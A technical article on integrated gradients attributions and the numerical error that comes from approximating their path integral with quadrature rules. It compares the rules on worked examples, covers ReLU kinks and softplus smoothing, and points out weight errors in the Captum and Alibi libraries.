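# Numerical integration error and the completeness gap in integrated gradients

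## Integrated gradients and the integral behind them

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining one output of a neural network, such as the score for the class "camera" that a network computes from a photograph. It gives each input feature (here, each pixel value) an attribution, which is the share of a change in the score that the method credits to that feature. The attribution is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it. For images, people usually view the attributions as a heatmap.

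Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave integrated gradients its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) traces the formula to a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 for dividing a joint cost among the parties who cause it. The formula contains an integral, which software almost always replaces with a finite sum. Published attributions therefore carry a numerical error, which may or may not be negligible.

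### Why one gradient is not enough

The gradient of a function with many inputs is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input. The partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output $F$ changes when input $x_i$ changes slightly and every other input stays fixed. Deep learning software computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

In a linear model, the partial derivatives are the coefficients, and practitioners have long multiplied each coefficient by its feature value to see what drove a prediction. Multiplying each feature by its partial derivative at the input extends this method to deep networks, but it fails when the output changed greatly as a feature approached its input value and then leveled off.

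Sundararajan and colleagues show the failure with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises with slope 1 from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. Suppose the input is $x = 2$ and we want to explain why the output is 1 there but 0 at $x = 0$. There is only one feature, so it should get all the credit. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient is zero and gradient times input gives the feature no credit.

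The outputs of real networks flatten in the same way. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) took thirty random photographs and scaled the brightness of each from zero up to its true value, scoring them with the image classifier Inception. In every case the score of the winning class climbed and then levelled off, for most images by a fifth of full brightness. The gradient at the full image can then be misleading. For a picture that Inception labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, the pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas left the label unchanged and raised the score slightly, to 0.9966.

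### The baseline, the path and the formula

The remedy is to use the gradients along the whole path from a baseline, $x'$, to the input. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of the features. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one by arguing that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. They suggest a black image for image models and, for text models, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. They also recommend a baseline for which the model's output is near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output for the input itself rather than just a difference between two outputs.

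From the baseline, the method moves to the input $x$ along a straight line. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 marks the position on it:

$$x' + \alpha\,(x - x').$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the baseline, at $\alpha = 1$ the input, and with a black baseline the points between are darker copies of the photograph. The integrated gradient of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

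Since $\alpha$ runs over an interval of length one, the integral is the average of the partial derivative along the path. The factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from baseline to input. The attribution is therefore the average slope times this change, so it has the units of the model's output.

In the one-variable network the path from 0 to 2 is $x = 2\alpha$. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½, the distance is 2, and the attribution is 1, which is the whole rise. (The slope has no value at the corner, $x = 1$, but a single point contributes nothing to an integral.)

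Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a feature whose value equals its baseline value always receives zero attribution, however much the model relies on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient whose blood sugar reads 0, which would be fatal but receives zero attribution against a baseline of zeros. This problem comes from the choice of baseline, so computing the integral more accurately does not fix it.

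### Completeness

The exact attributions add up to the change in output between baseline and input:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This property is completeness, and the proof takes three steps. Start by writing the output along the path as a function of the single number $\alpha$:

$$\varphi(\alpha) = F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big), \qquad \varphi(0) = F(x'), \qquad \varphi(1) = F(x).$$

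Now ask how fast $\varphi$ changes. When $\alpha$ grows a little, every feature moves at once, feature $i$ at the rate $x_i - x'_i$. The chain rule adds up their effects:

$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

The terms on the right are exactly the quantities that integrated gradients integrates, one for each feature. Adding the attributions therefore amounts to integrating $\varphi'$, and the fundamental theorem of calculus supplies the answer:

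$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \varphi'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \varphi(1) - \varphi(0) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Inception's input is a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels, so it has 150,528 features, each with its own integral. The sum of these integrals is a single integral over one variable, and evaluating the model at $x$ and $x'$ is enough to find its value without integrating.

The values of $F$ at the input and baseline determine the sum of the attributions, but not how that sum is split between features. For example, let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. Along the path both features equal $\alpha$, so the two integrands are $2\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$, and the attributions are ⅔ and ⅓. The summed integrand is $3\alpha^2$, the derivative of $\varphi(\alpha) = \alpha^3$, so the attributions sum to $F(1, 1) - F(0, 0) = 1$.

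The endpoints alone do not determine how the total is split among the features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) apply the same proof to any smooth path between baseline and input. The total is always $F(x) - F(x')$, but the shares depend on the path. An example from the 2017 paper is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input $(1, 3)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. On the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so it gets the full credit of 1. On a path that first raises $x_1$ to 1 and then raises $x_2$, the output changes only while $x_2$ is rising, so $x_2$ gets all the credit.

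Completeness also fixes the failure shown by the one-variable network. Sundararajan and colleagues want a feature to receive a non-zero attribution if it is the only one that differs from the baseline and the output changes, and they say that completeness guarantees this. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) tightens the argument. Completeness determines only the sum of the attributions, so the argument also needs the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, which makes the attributions of the unchanged features zero and assigns the whole difference in output to the changed feature.

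The proof needs a condition on the model, because ReLU networks have corners where the derivative does not exist. Isolated corners along the path do not invalidate the proof, because the fundamental theorem applies to each stretch between them and the intermediate values cancel when $\varphi$ is continuous. The 2017 paper requires the function to be continuous and the points where its partial derivatives are discontinuous to have measure zero, meaning that they fill no volume in the space of inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that this is not quite enough, using $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The line $x_1 = x_2$ has no area in the plane, but the whole path lies on it. The partial derivatives exist nowhere along the path, so the integrated gradients are undefined, even though the output there is the smooth function $\varphi(\alpha) = \alpha$. Such cases are rare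 with real data, but ruling them out requires a condition on the path itself.

### Why the separate integrals resist calculation

Integrating a function by hand means finding an antiderivative, a function whose derivative is the integrand. For the sum over all features, $\varphi$, the model evaluated at points on the path, is already an antiderivative. A single feature's integrand is only one term of $\varphi'$, and the network computes nothing whose derivative is that term alone.

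School calculus was enough to evaluate the integral for the small polynomial above. A deep network composes many layers of non-linear functions, so the partial derivative along the path is a long product of terms that all vary with $\alpha$. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which deals with networks that take graphs as input, names the activation functions and normalisation layers as the parts that make the integrand analytically difficult.

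ReLU networks look more promising because they are piecewise linear. Along the path, the gradient is constant on each linear piece and jumps at the break points between pieces. If the positions of the break points were known, the integral would reduce to a weighted sum. But they depend on every layer's weights and on the path, and can't be read directly from the network. *Neural Networks are Integrable* (2023) describes the task as integrating a piecewise-linear function without explicit knowledge of its break points. *SyReNN* (2021), which presents a tool for finding them, dates the first method for doing so to 2019. Exact calculation is therefore possible for some kinds of network, but it requires extra machinery, and in everyday practice the integral is approximated.

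### The finite sum and the advice to check it

Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral by cutting the path into $m$ equal steps and evaluating the gradient once per step:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{1}{m}.$$

The formula evaluates the gradient at the end of each step nearer the input, $\alpha = 1/m, 2/m, \ldots, 1$, and treats it as constant over the step. This is a right-endpoint sum, one of several possible rules. Because one backward pass yields the partial derivatives for all features, the amount of computation depends on $m$ and hardly at all on the number of features.

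With $m = 1$ the only evaluation happens at the input itself. If the baseline is zero, the result is gradient times input, as Sarpong and Commey note. The method that gave zero credit in the one-variable network is therefore the coarsest version of this same sum. More steps bring the total closer to the truth, from below or from above depending on the function:

| Steps $m$ | Computed total, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from 0 to 2 | Computed total, $x_1^2 x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1) |
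|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 11 | 0.909 | 1.140 |
| 51 | 0.980 | 1.030 |
| 301 | 0.997 | 1.005 |
| Exact integral | 1 | 1 |

In the left column, the slope drops at the corner, so its value at the right end of the step containing the corner is lower than its average over that step. In the right column, the summed integrand keeps growing along the path, so its value at the right end of every step is higher than its average over the step.

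For a real network nobody has the exact attributions to put in the last row, but the exact total is there for the price of two model evaluations. Hence the paper's advice to developers to "check that the attributions approximately adds up to the difference" between the two scores, and otherwise to increase $m$. (The paper calls $m$ the "step-size" at that point. It means the number of steps, for which it suggests 20 to 300.)

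### Exact and computed attributions

The name "integrated gradients" refers to both the integral and the sum that approximates it. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues gave the approximation and then said they would "abuse the term" integrated gradients to refer to it. Most later writing does the same without the warning. But completeness is a property of the integral. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) note in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* that the exact method has this property, while the approximation people compute in practice "need not". So when Sarpong and Commey enter "yes" under completeness for integrated gradients in their comparison of path methods, the entry is right for the integral but only approximately right for a heatmap made with 50 steps.

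The amount by which the computed attributions miss is the completeness gap,

$$\delta = \sum_i \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x) - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big).$$

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes a variant of integrated gradients that uses a different path. It proves completeness, notes that the proof is exact only in the continuous limit, and reports $\delta$ for its own experiments.

Even the earliest published examples show a small mismatch. In one example from the 2016 paper, a language model takes the input "the shareholders claimed more" and assigns the next word, "than", a probability of 0.5307. The attributions of the four input words are −0.1814, −0.1363, 0.1890 and 0.6609, which sum to 0.5322. The paper does not report the model's score at the baseline, so the difference of 0.0015 equals the completeness gap only if that score was zero.

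## Rules for approximating the integral

The right-endpoint sum is one of several recipes for replacing the integral with a finite sum. Such a recipe is a quadrature rule, and all the common ones have the same form:

$$\int_0^1 g(\alpha)\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_k w_k\,g(\alpha_k).$$

The function $g$ is the integrand, which for a single feature is the partial derivative along the path times $(x_i - x'_i)$. The path positions $\alpha_k$ are the nodes, and the factors $w_k$ are the weights. Each node requires one gradient evaluation, which is a forward and a backward pass through the network.

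All features share the same nodes and weights, so the sum of the computed attributions equals the rule applied to the summed integrand, $\varphi'$. The completeness gap is therefore the rule's error on $\varphi'$, and standard quadrature error theory applies to it.

### Rules with equal steps

The left and midpoint rules differ from the right-endpoint sum, or right rule, only in where they evaluate the integrand within each of the $m$ equal steps. The left rule evaluates it at the end of the step nearer the baseline, and the midpoint rule evaluates it halfway through the step.

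The trapezoid rule evaluates the integrand at both ends of each step and takes the area under the straight line between the two values. Neighbouring steps share a node, so $m$ steps need only $m + 1$ evaluations. Simpson's rule takes the steps in pairs and fits a parabola through the three nodes of each pair, so $m$ must be even. In the table, $M_j$ is the largest absolute value of the integrand's $j$-th derivative on the path.

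| Rule | Nodes | Weights | Gradient evaluations | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | $0, \tfrac1m, \ldots, \tfrac{m-1}{m}$ | $\tfrac1m$ each | $m$ | $M_1/(2m)$ |
| Right | $\tfrac1m, \tfrac2m, \ldots, 1$ | $\tfrac1m$ each | $m$ | $M_1/(2m)$ |
| Midpoint | $\tfrac{1}{2m}, \tfrac{3}{2m}, \ldots, 1 - \tfrac{1}{2m}$ | $\tfrac1m$ each | $m$ | $M_2/(24m^2)$ |
| Trapezoid | $0, \tfrac1m, \ldots, 1$ | $\tfrac1m$, but $\tfrac{1}{2m}$ at the two ends | $m+1$ | $M_2/(12m^2)$ |
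| Simpson | $0, \tfrac1m, \ldots, 1$ | $\tfrac{1}{3m}$ times 1, 4, 2, 4, …, 2, 4, 1 | $m+1$ | $M_4/(180m^4)$ |

The bound for the left and right rules assumes that the integrand's slope never exceeds $M_1$ in magnitude. Within a step, the integrand then differs from its value at the node by at most $M_1$ times the distance from the node, which averages half a step. The midpoint rule puts the node in the middle of the step, so if the integrand is a straight line, the errors on either side cancel. The trapezoid rule is also exact for straight lines, so both rules have errors only when the integrand curves. Doubling $m$ halves the bound for the left and right rules, quarters it for the midpoint and trapezoid rules, and divides it by sixteen for Simpson's rule.

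The function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^3 x_2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, shows the difference in numbers. Both features equal $\alpha$ along the path, so the integrands are $3\alpha^3$ and $\alpha^3$, the exact attributions are 0.75 and 0.25, and the summed integrand is $4\alpha^3$. With $m = 4$ the left rule evaluates it at 0, ¼, ½ and ¾ and obtains

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 4\left(0 + \tfrac{1}{64} + \tfrac{8}{64} + \tfrac{27}{64}\right) = \tfrac{36}{64} = 0.5625.$$

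| Rule ($m = 4$) | Evaluations | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 0.422 | 0.141 | 0.5625 |
| Right | 4 | 1.172 | 0.391 | 1.5625 |
| Trapezoid | 5 | 0.797 | 0.266 | 1.0625 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0.727 | 0.242 | 0.96875 |
| Simpson | 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Exact | | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The right rule overshoots, as it did for $x_1^2 x_2$, and the left rule falls short. The trapezoid total is the average of the two. Because the curve bends upward, the straight lines of the trapezoid rule lie above it, and the midpoint rule misses in the other direction by half as much. Simpson's rule is exact here because the fourth derivative of a cubic is zero. (Every rule in the table also preserves the 3 to 1 split between the features, but only because both integrands are multiples of $\alpha^3$. Integrands of different shapes would have different relative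 errors.)

With $m = 8$, the left rule's gap shrinks from −0.4375 to about −0.234 and the midpoint rule's from −0.031 to −0.008. Bringing the gap below 1% of the total takes 200 evaluations with the left rule and 8 with the midpoint rule. For a given $m$, both rules use the same number of gradients, and the midpoint rule only shifts each node by half a step.

### Gauss-Legendre nodes

All of these rules space their nodes evenly and adjust only the weights. In 1814, Carl Friedrich Gauss derived a rule that adjusts both and, with $m$ nodes, integrates every polynomial of degree at most $2m - 1$ exactly. This is plausible because the nodes and weights give $2m$ numbers to choose and a polynomial of degree $2m - 1$ has $2m$ coefficients, and it has a short proof.

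Mathematicians usually state the rule for the interval from −1 to 1, with a variable $t$. The Legendre polynomial $P_m$ has degree $m$, and its product with any polynomial of lower degree integrates to zero over this interval. For example, $P_2(t) = (3t^2 - 1)/2$. The nodes are the $m$ roots of $P_m$, which are distinct and lie strictly inside the interval. The weights make the rule exact for all polynomials of degree up to $m - 1$. This gives $m$ conditions on $m$ weights, and exactly one set of weights satisfies them.

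Now take any polynomial $h$ of degree up to $2m - 1$ and divide it by $P_m$:

$$h(t) = q(t)\,P_m(t) + r(t),$$

where the quotient $q$ and the remainder $r$ both have degree at most $m - 1$. The product $q P_m$ integrates to zero because of the special property, so $h$ and $r$ have the same integral. At the nodes $P_m$ is zero, so $h$ and $r$ also have the same values there, and the rule gives the same sum for both. Since the rule is exact for $r$, it is exact for $h$.

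To use the Gauss–Legendre rule on a path from 0 to 1, software maps each node $t$ in $[-1, 1]$ to $\alpha = (1 + t)/2$ and halves each weight, because the new interval is half as long. The nodes of the two-point rule are the roots of $P_2$, which are $\pm 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about ±0.577, each with weight 1. On the path they become 0.2113 and 0.7887, each with weight ½. The summed integrand $4\alpha^3$ is 0.0377 at the first node and 1.9623 at the second, and the average of the exact values is 1, which equals the integral.

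The remainder in this case is the straight line $\tfrac{10}{3}\alpha - \tfrac23$. It crosses the cubic curve at the two nodes, and the area under it from 0 to 1 is also 1. Two gradients therefore give the exact integral, while the left rule only approximates it even with hundreds. The same method would give exact attributions for a network built entirely from polynomials, given enough nodes for its degree.

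For other smooth integrands the error of $m$ Gauss-Legendre nodes is at most

$$\frac{(m!)^4}{(2m+1)\,\big((2m)!\big)^3}\,M_{2m}.$$

With two nodes, the error bound is $M_4/4320$, smaller than the $M_4/2880$ of Simpson's rule with three. The factor multiplying the derivative bound shrinks so fast as $m$ grows that the error falls faster than any fixed power of $1/m$, as long as the high derivatives do not grow equally fast. One practical drawback is that each $m$ has its own set of nodes. Doubling the steps of a trapezoid sum reuses all the old gradients, while going from 50 to 100 Gauss-Legendre nodes means computing 100 new ones.

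### Smoothness in terms of the model

The bounds depend on derivatives of the integrand, which a user rarely knows. For the left and right rules they can at least be restated in terms of the network. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, give such a bound for the right-endpoint rule. They study networks that predict disease from genetic variants and brain scans, and they integrate along paths made of straight segments. Suppose the gradient is Lipschitz with constant $L$, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. The error in the total for one segment is then at most

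$$\frac{L\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2m},$$

where $\Delta$ is the displacement from one end of the segment to the other. This is the bound $M_1/(2m)$ again, since the slope of $\varphi'$ cannot exceed $L\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. The square matters: a baseline twice as far from the input can quadruple the error at the same step count. But Niwarthana and colleagues point out that nobody knows $L$ directly, so the formula explains how the error scales without telling anyone how many steps to take.

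Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic On-Manifold Shapley via Optimal Generative Flows*, tested the predicted orders on a function with a known answer. They drew 50,000 inputs with ten features each, used the sum of the features' sines as the model, and integrated along straight lines from zero with 10 to 200 steps. On logarithmic axes, the left rule's error fell with slope −0.9967 and the midpoint rule's with slope −2.0004, almost exactly the theoretical −1 and −2. Because a sum of sines is extremely smooth, this result is better evidence for the formulas than for how the error will behave on an image classifier.

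The same paper also reports errors for a real classifier, using only the left rule. Its paths come from a generative flow, a model that gradually turns random noise into realistic images. Running the flow backward from a photograph produces a slightly curved path to a noise image, which serves as the baseline. For a ResNet-18 classifier of bird photographs, the relative error in the total was 19.30% with 10 steps, 5.34% with 50 and 1.34% with 200. Using 20 times as many steps cut the error by a factor of about 14, compared with the factor of 20 that the $1/m$ rule predicts.

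Zhang and colleagues use the left rule because it is simple, and they note that the midpoint rule can reach second-order accuracy when the scores and paths are smooth enough. It probably would not do so for this classifier, ResNet-18, because the network's ReLUs make its gradient jump.

### What a ReLU kink does

The network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2, gives a simple example of an integrand with a jump. The integrand is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the exact integral is 1. At the kink, $\alpha = ½$, the slope is undefined, but software usually treats ReLU's slope at zero as 0, which makes the integrand 0 there.

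With two Gauss-Legendre nodes, one falls on each side of the kink. The node at 0.2113 contributes ½ · 2 = 1 and the other contributes nothing, so the total is exact. Three nodes lie at 0.1127, 0.5 and 0.8873, with weights 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18. The slope is non-zero only at 0.1127, so the total is 5/18 · 2, or about 0.556, and the extra gradient evaluation increases the error from zero to 44%.

| Evaluations | Gauss-Legendre | Midpoint | Right |
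|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.716 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 51 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

The exact answers in the table are a coincidence, because this kink happens to be at ½ and an even number of symmetric nodes puts half the weight on each side of that point. With an odd number, the middle node lands on the kink, and its whole weight goes to a slope of 0 when half of it should go to a slope of 2. As a result, 51 Gauss-Legendre nodes give a larger error than 51 steps of the crude right-endpoint rule.

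The guarantee fails because all the bounds contain derivatives of the integrand. The integrand has no derivative at a jump, so there is no finite $M_1$, $M_2$ or $M_4$ to put into the formulas. A jump of size $J$ at position $c$ causes an error equal to $J$ times the difference between the weight that the rule places beyond $c$ and the true length $1 - c$. No rule with $m$ nodes can match that length much more closely than the weight of a single node, which is roughly $1/m$. The match can also get better or worse from one $m$ to the next, depending on where the nodes fall around the kink. In the table, the right-endpoint total drops from 0.667 to 0.5 when the number of steps goes from three to four.

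The left and right rules still have a guaranteed error bound. Within a step, the integrand's average differs from its value at either endpoint by at most its total variation in that step, meaning the sum of its rises and falls. Each of the $m$ steps has width $1/m$, so the total error is at most $V/m$, where $V$ is the total variation along the path, including jumps. For the one-variable network, $V$ is 2, and the right rule with an even $m$ has an error of exactly $2/m$. With a kink, the normally more accurate rules therefore lose their advantage over the left and right rules, whose error is still of order $1/m$.

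Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, a tutorial for a widely used explanation library for PyTorch models, contains two examples that happen to show the same effect. In the first, the kink lies at ½, and the completeness gap is 0.00001 with the library's default of 50 Gauss-Legendre nodes. In the second, the output is zero for the first third of the path and then climbs to 2 with slope 3, and the gap is 0.0057 even with 100 nodes. The printed attributions are 3.3428 and −1.3371, while the exact values are 3.3333 and −1.3333. The nodes beyond the kink have a combined weight of 0.6686, but that part of the path has length 0.6667.

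For this second example, the simpler rules do about as well as Gauss-Legendre. With 100 steps, the gap is −0.02 for the left rule, 0.01 for the right and midpoint rules, and −0.005 for the trapezoid rule, slightly smaller than the gap for Gauss-Legendre.

For the raw class scores of a deep ReLU network, the summed integrand is piecewise constant with many jumps, so it has no curvature for a high-order rule to exploit. Such a rule may still help when the jumps are small and numerous, because the integrand is then close to a smooth curve. How much it helps in practice has to be measured on real networks. Another way to reduce the error is to place more integration steps where the gradient changes most.

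### Smoothing the kinks with softplus

The jump itself can also go. Softplus is a smooth stand-in for ReLU,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right),$$

which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Its slope is the logistic function $1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, which climbs from 0 to 1 over a stretch of a few multiples of $1/\beta$ where ReLU's slope jumps. Swapping one for the other in a trained network requires no retraining.

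In the second Captum example, the output along the path equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(3\alpha - 1)$, and the midpoint rule leaves a gap of 0.1 with 10 steps and −0.05 with 20. Replacing ReLU with softplus ($\beta = 10$) reduces the gap to 0.0015 with 10 steps and to less than 0.00001 with 20. The total change in output that the attributions divide up is almost the same (1.999995 instead of 2).

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, supply a bound for the one-layer network $F(x) = \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(w \cdot x)$. Along a straight path $w \cdot x$ changes at a constant rate, so each feature's integrand only rises or only falls. The exact integral must therefore lie between the left and the right sum. The two sums share all their nodes except the endpoints of the path, so they differ by $(g(1) - g(0))/m$, and the error cannot be larger than that. The logistic function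 is never steeper than $\beta/4$, which limits how far $g(1)$ can be from $g(0)$. Setting aside the size of the weights and the length of the path, the number of steps needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ in one feature is at most of order

$$\frac{d\beta}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the total costs another factor of $d$.

This bound overstates how much smoothing helps ordinary integrated gradients. The logistic function stays between 0 and 1, so $g(1) - g(0)$ is at most $|w_i(x_i - x'_i)|$ however large $\beta$ is. For a one-layer network with plain ReLU, the approximation therefore already converges at the rate $1/m$. Smoothing helps by restoring the faster convergence of the better rules, as in the example with 10 and 20 steps.

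For the method that Janizek and colleagues introduce, smoothing is indispensable. Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients to its own output, to measure how pairs of features interact, and so it integrates second derivatives. In a ReLU network these are zero wherever they exist, and the method would find no interactions at all. With softplus the second derivative is a peak at the former kink, which gets taller and narrower as $\beta$ grows. Their bound on the number of points is of order $d\beta^2/\varepsilon$, so halving $\beta$ cuts it to a quarter. (One inequality in the printed proof has a factor of $(2k - 1)/k$, which tends to 2 as the number of points $k$ grows. A $k$-by-$k$ grid calls for $k^2$ in the denominator, and only then does the error shrink.)

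The theorem covers a single layer. For deeper networks, the paper reports an experiment on two randomly initialised networks, with 5 and 10 hidden layers of 50 units each, using ten random inputs of 100 features. The summed interactions approached the change in output with fewer points when $\beta$ was smaller, and the effect was stronger in the deeper network. Neither network was trained, and the experiment tested Integrated Hessians, so it supports the idea for ordinary attributions only by analogy.

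Smoothing also changes the model slightly, so the attributions explain the smoothed model and add up to its change in output, not the original's. Janizek and colleagues rely on a proof by Dombrowski and colleagues that outputs and attributions change very little. A smaller $\beta$ makes the integral easier to approximate but the smoothed model less faithful to the original. Many language models don't need this smoothing because their activation functions are already smooth. DistilBERT, for instance, uses GELU, which Janizek and colleagues left unchanged.

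### Random nodes

Another option is to draw the nodes at random between 0 and 1 and average the integrand over them. The typical error is then the integrand's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many gradients. For $4\alpha^3$, the standard deviation is 1.13. With four random nodes, the typical error is 0.57, about the same as the right-endpoint rule's error with four steps. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes nearly 13,000 random nodes, compared with about 200 steps for the right-endpoint rule.

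Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, make the same comparison for a variant that averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn at random from the path. They prove that this average equals a single integral along the original path, with the gradient at each position $\alpha$ weighted by the probability of drawing a baseline before $\alpha$. A right-endpoint sum approximates that integral with an error of order $1/m$ for smooth models, while random sampling has an error of order $m^{-1/2}$. In a test on a sigmoid function of three variables, the deterministic sum was orders of magnitude more accurate than random sampling for the same number of gradients.

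This carries over to ordinary integrated gradients because the argument applies to one-dimensional integrals in general. It holds even when there are kinks, because although the random error does not depend on smoothness, its $m^{-1/2}$ rate is still worse than the $V/m$ bound that the left and right rules guarantee. Random nodes make more sense when there is more to average over than the path. Expected gradients, for example, averages over many baselines from the training data. It draws a baseline and a path position together for each gradient evaluation, and the $m^{-1/2}$ rate holds however many quantities vary at once.

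### Library defaults, and weights that do not sum to 1

Captum offers five rules: left, right, midpoint, trapezoid and Gauss-Legendre. The default is Gauss-Legendre with 50 nodes. The code computes the gradients at all 50 nodes in one batch, unless the user sets a smaller batch size to save memory. It returns the completeness gap, called the convergence delta, only if the user asks for it. The tutorial justifies the default by saying that Gauss-Legendre "approximates the fastest". This is true of smooth integrands, but the tutorial's second example shows that it isn't true of every network.

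Alibi, an explanation library from Seldon, has the same five rules, and *Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods* describes the module as a copy of Captum's. A comment in the code credits Xue Feng and her intern Hauroun Habeeb with proposing Gauss-Legendre for this purpose. The code takes the nodes and weights from NumPy and maps them to the interval from 0 to 1 as described above. Neither Alibi nor Captum includes Simpson's rule.

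The weights of any rule must add up to 1. In a linear model, for example, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the computed total is the true total times the sum of the weights, and any deviation from 1 causes a proportional error in the attributions.

*Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) gives a sum that breaks this condition. The sum has $m + 1$ terms, from $k = 0$ to $k = m$, each with weight $1/m$. The weights add up to $1 + 1/m$, so the formula overstates a linear model's total by a fraction $1/m$. That is 2% with 50 steps, and between 0.5% and 0.1% for the 200 to 1000 steps that Bhat and Raychowdhury call typical. For other models, the excess over a correct trapezoid sum is $(\varphi'(0) + \varphi'(1))/(2m)$, which is small when the output is nearly flat at both ends of the path. The code used in the experiments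 may differ from the printed formula.

The trapezoid option in Alibi errs the other way. For $n$ steps, it places $n$ nodes from 0 to 1 inclusive, which leaves $n - 1$ gaps between them, but it gives the inner nodes a weight of $1/n$ and the two end nodes half of that. The weights add up to $1 - 1/n$, so every attribution is too small by that factor. On $x_1^3 x_2$ with five nodes, the correct trapezoid total is 1.0625, and Alibi's weights give 0.85. These weights also remove the rule's main advantage, since they add an error of order $1/n$, which outweighs the trapezoid rule's own error of order $1/n^2$.

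Such mistakes are easy to overlook because they shrink as the step count grows, like ordinary integration error. Running the code on a linear model reveals them, because with correct quadrature weights the completeness gap is zero, up to rounding, at any step count.

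## What the completeness gap measures and what it misses

The completeness gap, $\delta$, compares the sum of the computed attributions with the known change in output. Besides this signed form, it has an absolute and a relative form:

$$|\delta| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|\delta|}{|F(x) - F(x')|}.$$

The signed gap, $\delta$, is positive when the attributions add up to more than the change in output and negative when they add up to less. The absolute gap is $\delta$ without its sign, and the relative gap is the absolute gap divided by the change in output. The signed and absolute gaps have the units of the output, so a gap of 0.05 means something different for a probability than for a logit, the raw class score before softmax.

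Captum computes the signed gap in a separate function, which runs the model once on the baseline and once on the input, with gradient tracking off. It then sums each example's attributions and subtracts the difference between the two outputs. With 50 nodes, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass, the two extra forward passes add roughly 1 to 2% to the computation. The function returns one gap per example, and taking absolute values before averaging over a batch keeps positive and negative gaps from canceling.

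### The error of a single integral

As noted earlier, the gap is the quadrature rule's error on the summed integrand, $\varphi'$. To prove this, add up the computed attributions for a rule with nodes $\alpha_k$ and weights $w_k$, and change the order of the two sums:

$$\sum_i \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x) = \sum_k w_k \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha_k(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k w_k\,\varphi'(\alpha_k).$$

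The inner sum is $\varphi'$ by the chain rule. The change in output is the exact integral of the same function, so

$$\delta = \sum_k w_k\,\varphi'(\alpha_k) - \int_0^1 \varphi'(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

Feng and colleagues prove this for the right-endpoint rule and a continuously differentiable model. They conclude that the gap can stand in for the numerical integration error. This is correct for the integral of $\varphi'$, which is the sum of the features' integrals, but the theorem doesn't cover the error in each feature's integral.

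### A lower bound on the per-feature errors

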